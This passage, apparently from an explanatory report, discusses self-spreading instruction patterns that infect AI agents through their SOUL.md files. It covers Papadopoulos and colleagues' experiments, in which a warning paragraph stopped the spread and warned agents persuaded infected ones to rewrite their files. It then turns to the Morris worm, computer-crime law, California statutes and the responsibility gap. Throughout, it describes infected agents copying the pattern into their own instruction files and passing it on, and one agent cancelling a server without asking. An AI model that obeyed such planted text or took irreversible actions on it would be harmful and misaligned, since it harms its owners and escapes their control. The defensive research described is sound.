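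An owner who wipes an agent's SOUL.md and leaves it blank may make the agent easier to infect than before. In the chain experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents with an undefined SOUL.md caught the pattern more easily than agents with tasks to do. Tasks helped mainly by distracting infected agents, which then forgot to pass the text on. A strong personality did not reliably protect agents, and one that was playing a pirate copied the whole text into its SOUL.md.

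### When warned agents cure infected ones

A better reset includes a warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to the default SOUL.md to warn agents that some other agents carried self-spreading patterns, and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one. The warning stopped all four of their action texts. They then ran their automated search for 15 generations against warned agents on Claude Haiku 4.5. The search tried more than 150 texts, and none spread beyond one hop.

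In many cases the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to rewrite its SOUL.md. One cured agent replaced the pattern with a note on the tricks in the text, credited the agent that had spotted the pattern, and told its future self to be sceptical of its own files.

Warnings could remove the need to reset every agent at once. In the example with twelve agents, cleaning one a day would clear them all within twelve days if every cleaned agent became immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues similarly say in a footnote that a working "vaccine" would be an exception to their argument about reinfection.

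The investigator shouldn't leave the cleanup to the agents, though. Owners should add the warning themselves. A cured host may still have a copy in a file it didn't check, and rewriting SOUL.md destroys the version the investigator needs as evidence. A message from a stranger's agent that reads "your file is infected, replace it with this" also looks just like an attack, and an agent that readily accepts such cures would be easy to infect.

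The researchers acknowledge that the warning could fail against a more sophisticated text that first persuades an agent to ignore its instructions. It may also cause false alarms. One warned agent apologised in case the message it had rejected was a genuine test.

### When the source is a model or a person

Changing a model is worthwhile only if clean sessions of that model keep producing the pattern, and the investigator has no evidence that they do. Withdrawing model C would not affect the eight active hosts. She might suspect C because its hosts have rewritten the page, but those hosts don't promote the company.

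If clean sessions did produce the pattern, the developer would have to retrain the model or block the pattern. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted all their texts, behaves as if the warning were always in its system prompt. Training can apparently protect a model in a similar way, then. The developer would have to check that either fix didn't also stop agents from passing on legitimate notices.

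If the draft were found and the designer proved to be the seeder, stopping him would prevent another release but wouldn't clean the twelve hosts. Even his full cooperation might not help much, as Robert Morris found in 1988 after releasing the first famous internet worm.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell who wanted to show how poor network security was. He wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and designed it to take up little computing time. It checked whether each machine already had a copy and normally moved on if so. But Morris worried that programmers would make their machines falsely report a copy, so he had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check each machine.

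Machines across the United States crashed. Morris and a friend sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000.

A jury convicted Morris, and he appealed, arguing that he hadn't intended any damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction. The law punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes loss. An earlier version had applied a mental requirement to both the access and the damage, but Congress had since dropped the requirement for damage. The court concluded that the government had to prove only that Morris intended the access. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

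Another appeals court rejected the same defence in 1996 under a later version of the law, as the legal scholar Orin Kerr notes in the NYU Law Review. Congress has since split the provision into separate offences. One, as worded in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, is to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally cause damage. A page of plain English might well count as information or a command. Other offences require intentional unauthorized access but not intent to damage. One of these requires recklessness, and the least serious requires only that the access caused damage and loss.

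So a seeder who meant the page as an experiment isn't safe just because it got out of hand. It is harder to say whether the seeder accessed anyone's computer. Morris exploited flaws in mail software, and the Second Circuit stressed that he hadn't used it to send or read mail. An instruction pattern, however, may arrive as an ordinary email that the owner's agent is supposed to read. The defence could argue that the owner invited such messages, and a prosecutor could reply that the invitation didn't extend to rewriting the agent's files or cancelling a server. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger, but it applies an old case to a new situation.

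### Operators and developers in California

The florist may prefer to sue the baker, whose agent sent her agent the page. In California, the baker can't defend himself by claiming that his agent caused the harm autonomously, because the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) denies that defence to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system. The law firm Baker Botts says the law starts on January 1, 2026, and FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) has the same wording as the bill.

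The statute removes one excuse but doesn't make the baker liable. It explicitly keeps other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The baker could argue that he had no reason to expect such a page, that most of the fault lies with whoever wrote it, and that the florist shouldn't have let her agent cancel a server without asking. His defence would be much weaker if another owner had warned him a week earlier and he had left his agent running.

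The same rule covers the companies behind models A, B and C. A developer can't blame its model's autonomy, but it can show that the model behaved normally and that a stranger's text caused the harm. This argument would be weak if the developer knew that clean sessions kept producing the pattern. An effective warning that is easy to add also makes it harder to claim that nobody could have prevented the harm. But the warning belongs in the agent's files, so the people who write the framework's default SOUL.md may be better placed to add it than the model's developer.

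The seeder may also fall under the statute. Under the law's definition, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce outputs, which a page of text doesn't do. The hosts fit that definition much better, and a seeder who rewrites their instructions has arguably modified or used them. Even if the statute didn't apply, the seeder could hardly escape liability by blaming the agents, since they were following the instructions on the page.

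A newer California law, SB 813, affects how developers can defend themselves. The original proposal would have given developers of certified models a defence against some civil claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The version the governor signed on September 9, 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits that defence. It sets up a system for recognising independent organisations that assess AI risks, and makes an audit to one of its standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Audits are voluntary, and the state has until January 1, 2028, to set the application requirements for these organisations.

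### Whether anyone had enough control

It may still seem unfair to hold any of these people responsible if none of them could predict what the agents would do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known version of this worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that people are responsible only for what they can control. Normally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But a machine that keeps learning can do things that neither could have predicted.

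In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible.

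The baker's agent resembles the lift because it changed after he set it up and its developer didn't choose the change. But the change is easier to find in the agent. Matthias contrasts neural networks with older systems that store their knowledge as explicit symbols, which people can inspect and correct. A host combines the two. Nobody can read a goal directly off the model's weights, but the baker could have opened SOUL.md and read it. That gives him some control, though it is unrealistic to expect him to check the file every morning, and its wording doesn't fully determine how a model will act on it.

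Johnson (2015) discusses Richard De George's opposing claim that humans, not technology, are always responsible for what people do with technology. On that view, people made the choices that allowed the harm in this case. Somebody let the agent read messages from strangers, somebody designed a file that the agent can edit and then reloads as its own instructions, and the florist let her agent cancel a server without asking. None of them chose the particular act, but each could have made it less likely.

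Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without explaining its dangers, but adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. The disagreement depends partly on whether there was a safer alternative. For agents there often is, since a framework can require approval before an irreversible step, and a short warning stopped the texts in the experiments. The responsibility gap is wider if a model produces the pattern in a way no reasonable test would have revealed.

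Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look larger than it has to be. A society can decide that somebody should pay for an accident without deciding that anyone deserves blame, and he mentions insurance and taxation as ways to share such costs. The California statute doesn't provide for that. If the seeder stays unknown, the baker couldn't have foreseen the page and the developers took reasonable care, the florist may have to bear the loss herself.

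Much then depends on whether she can prove what the developers knew. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. Establishing the facts against a company of that size can be expensive. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. A florist who has lost a week of orders couldn't pay for that much access, and a company has little reason to give it to her for free.
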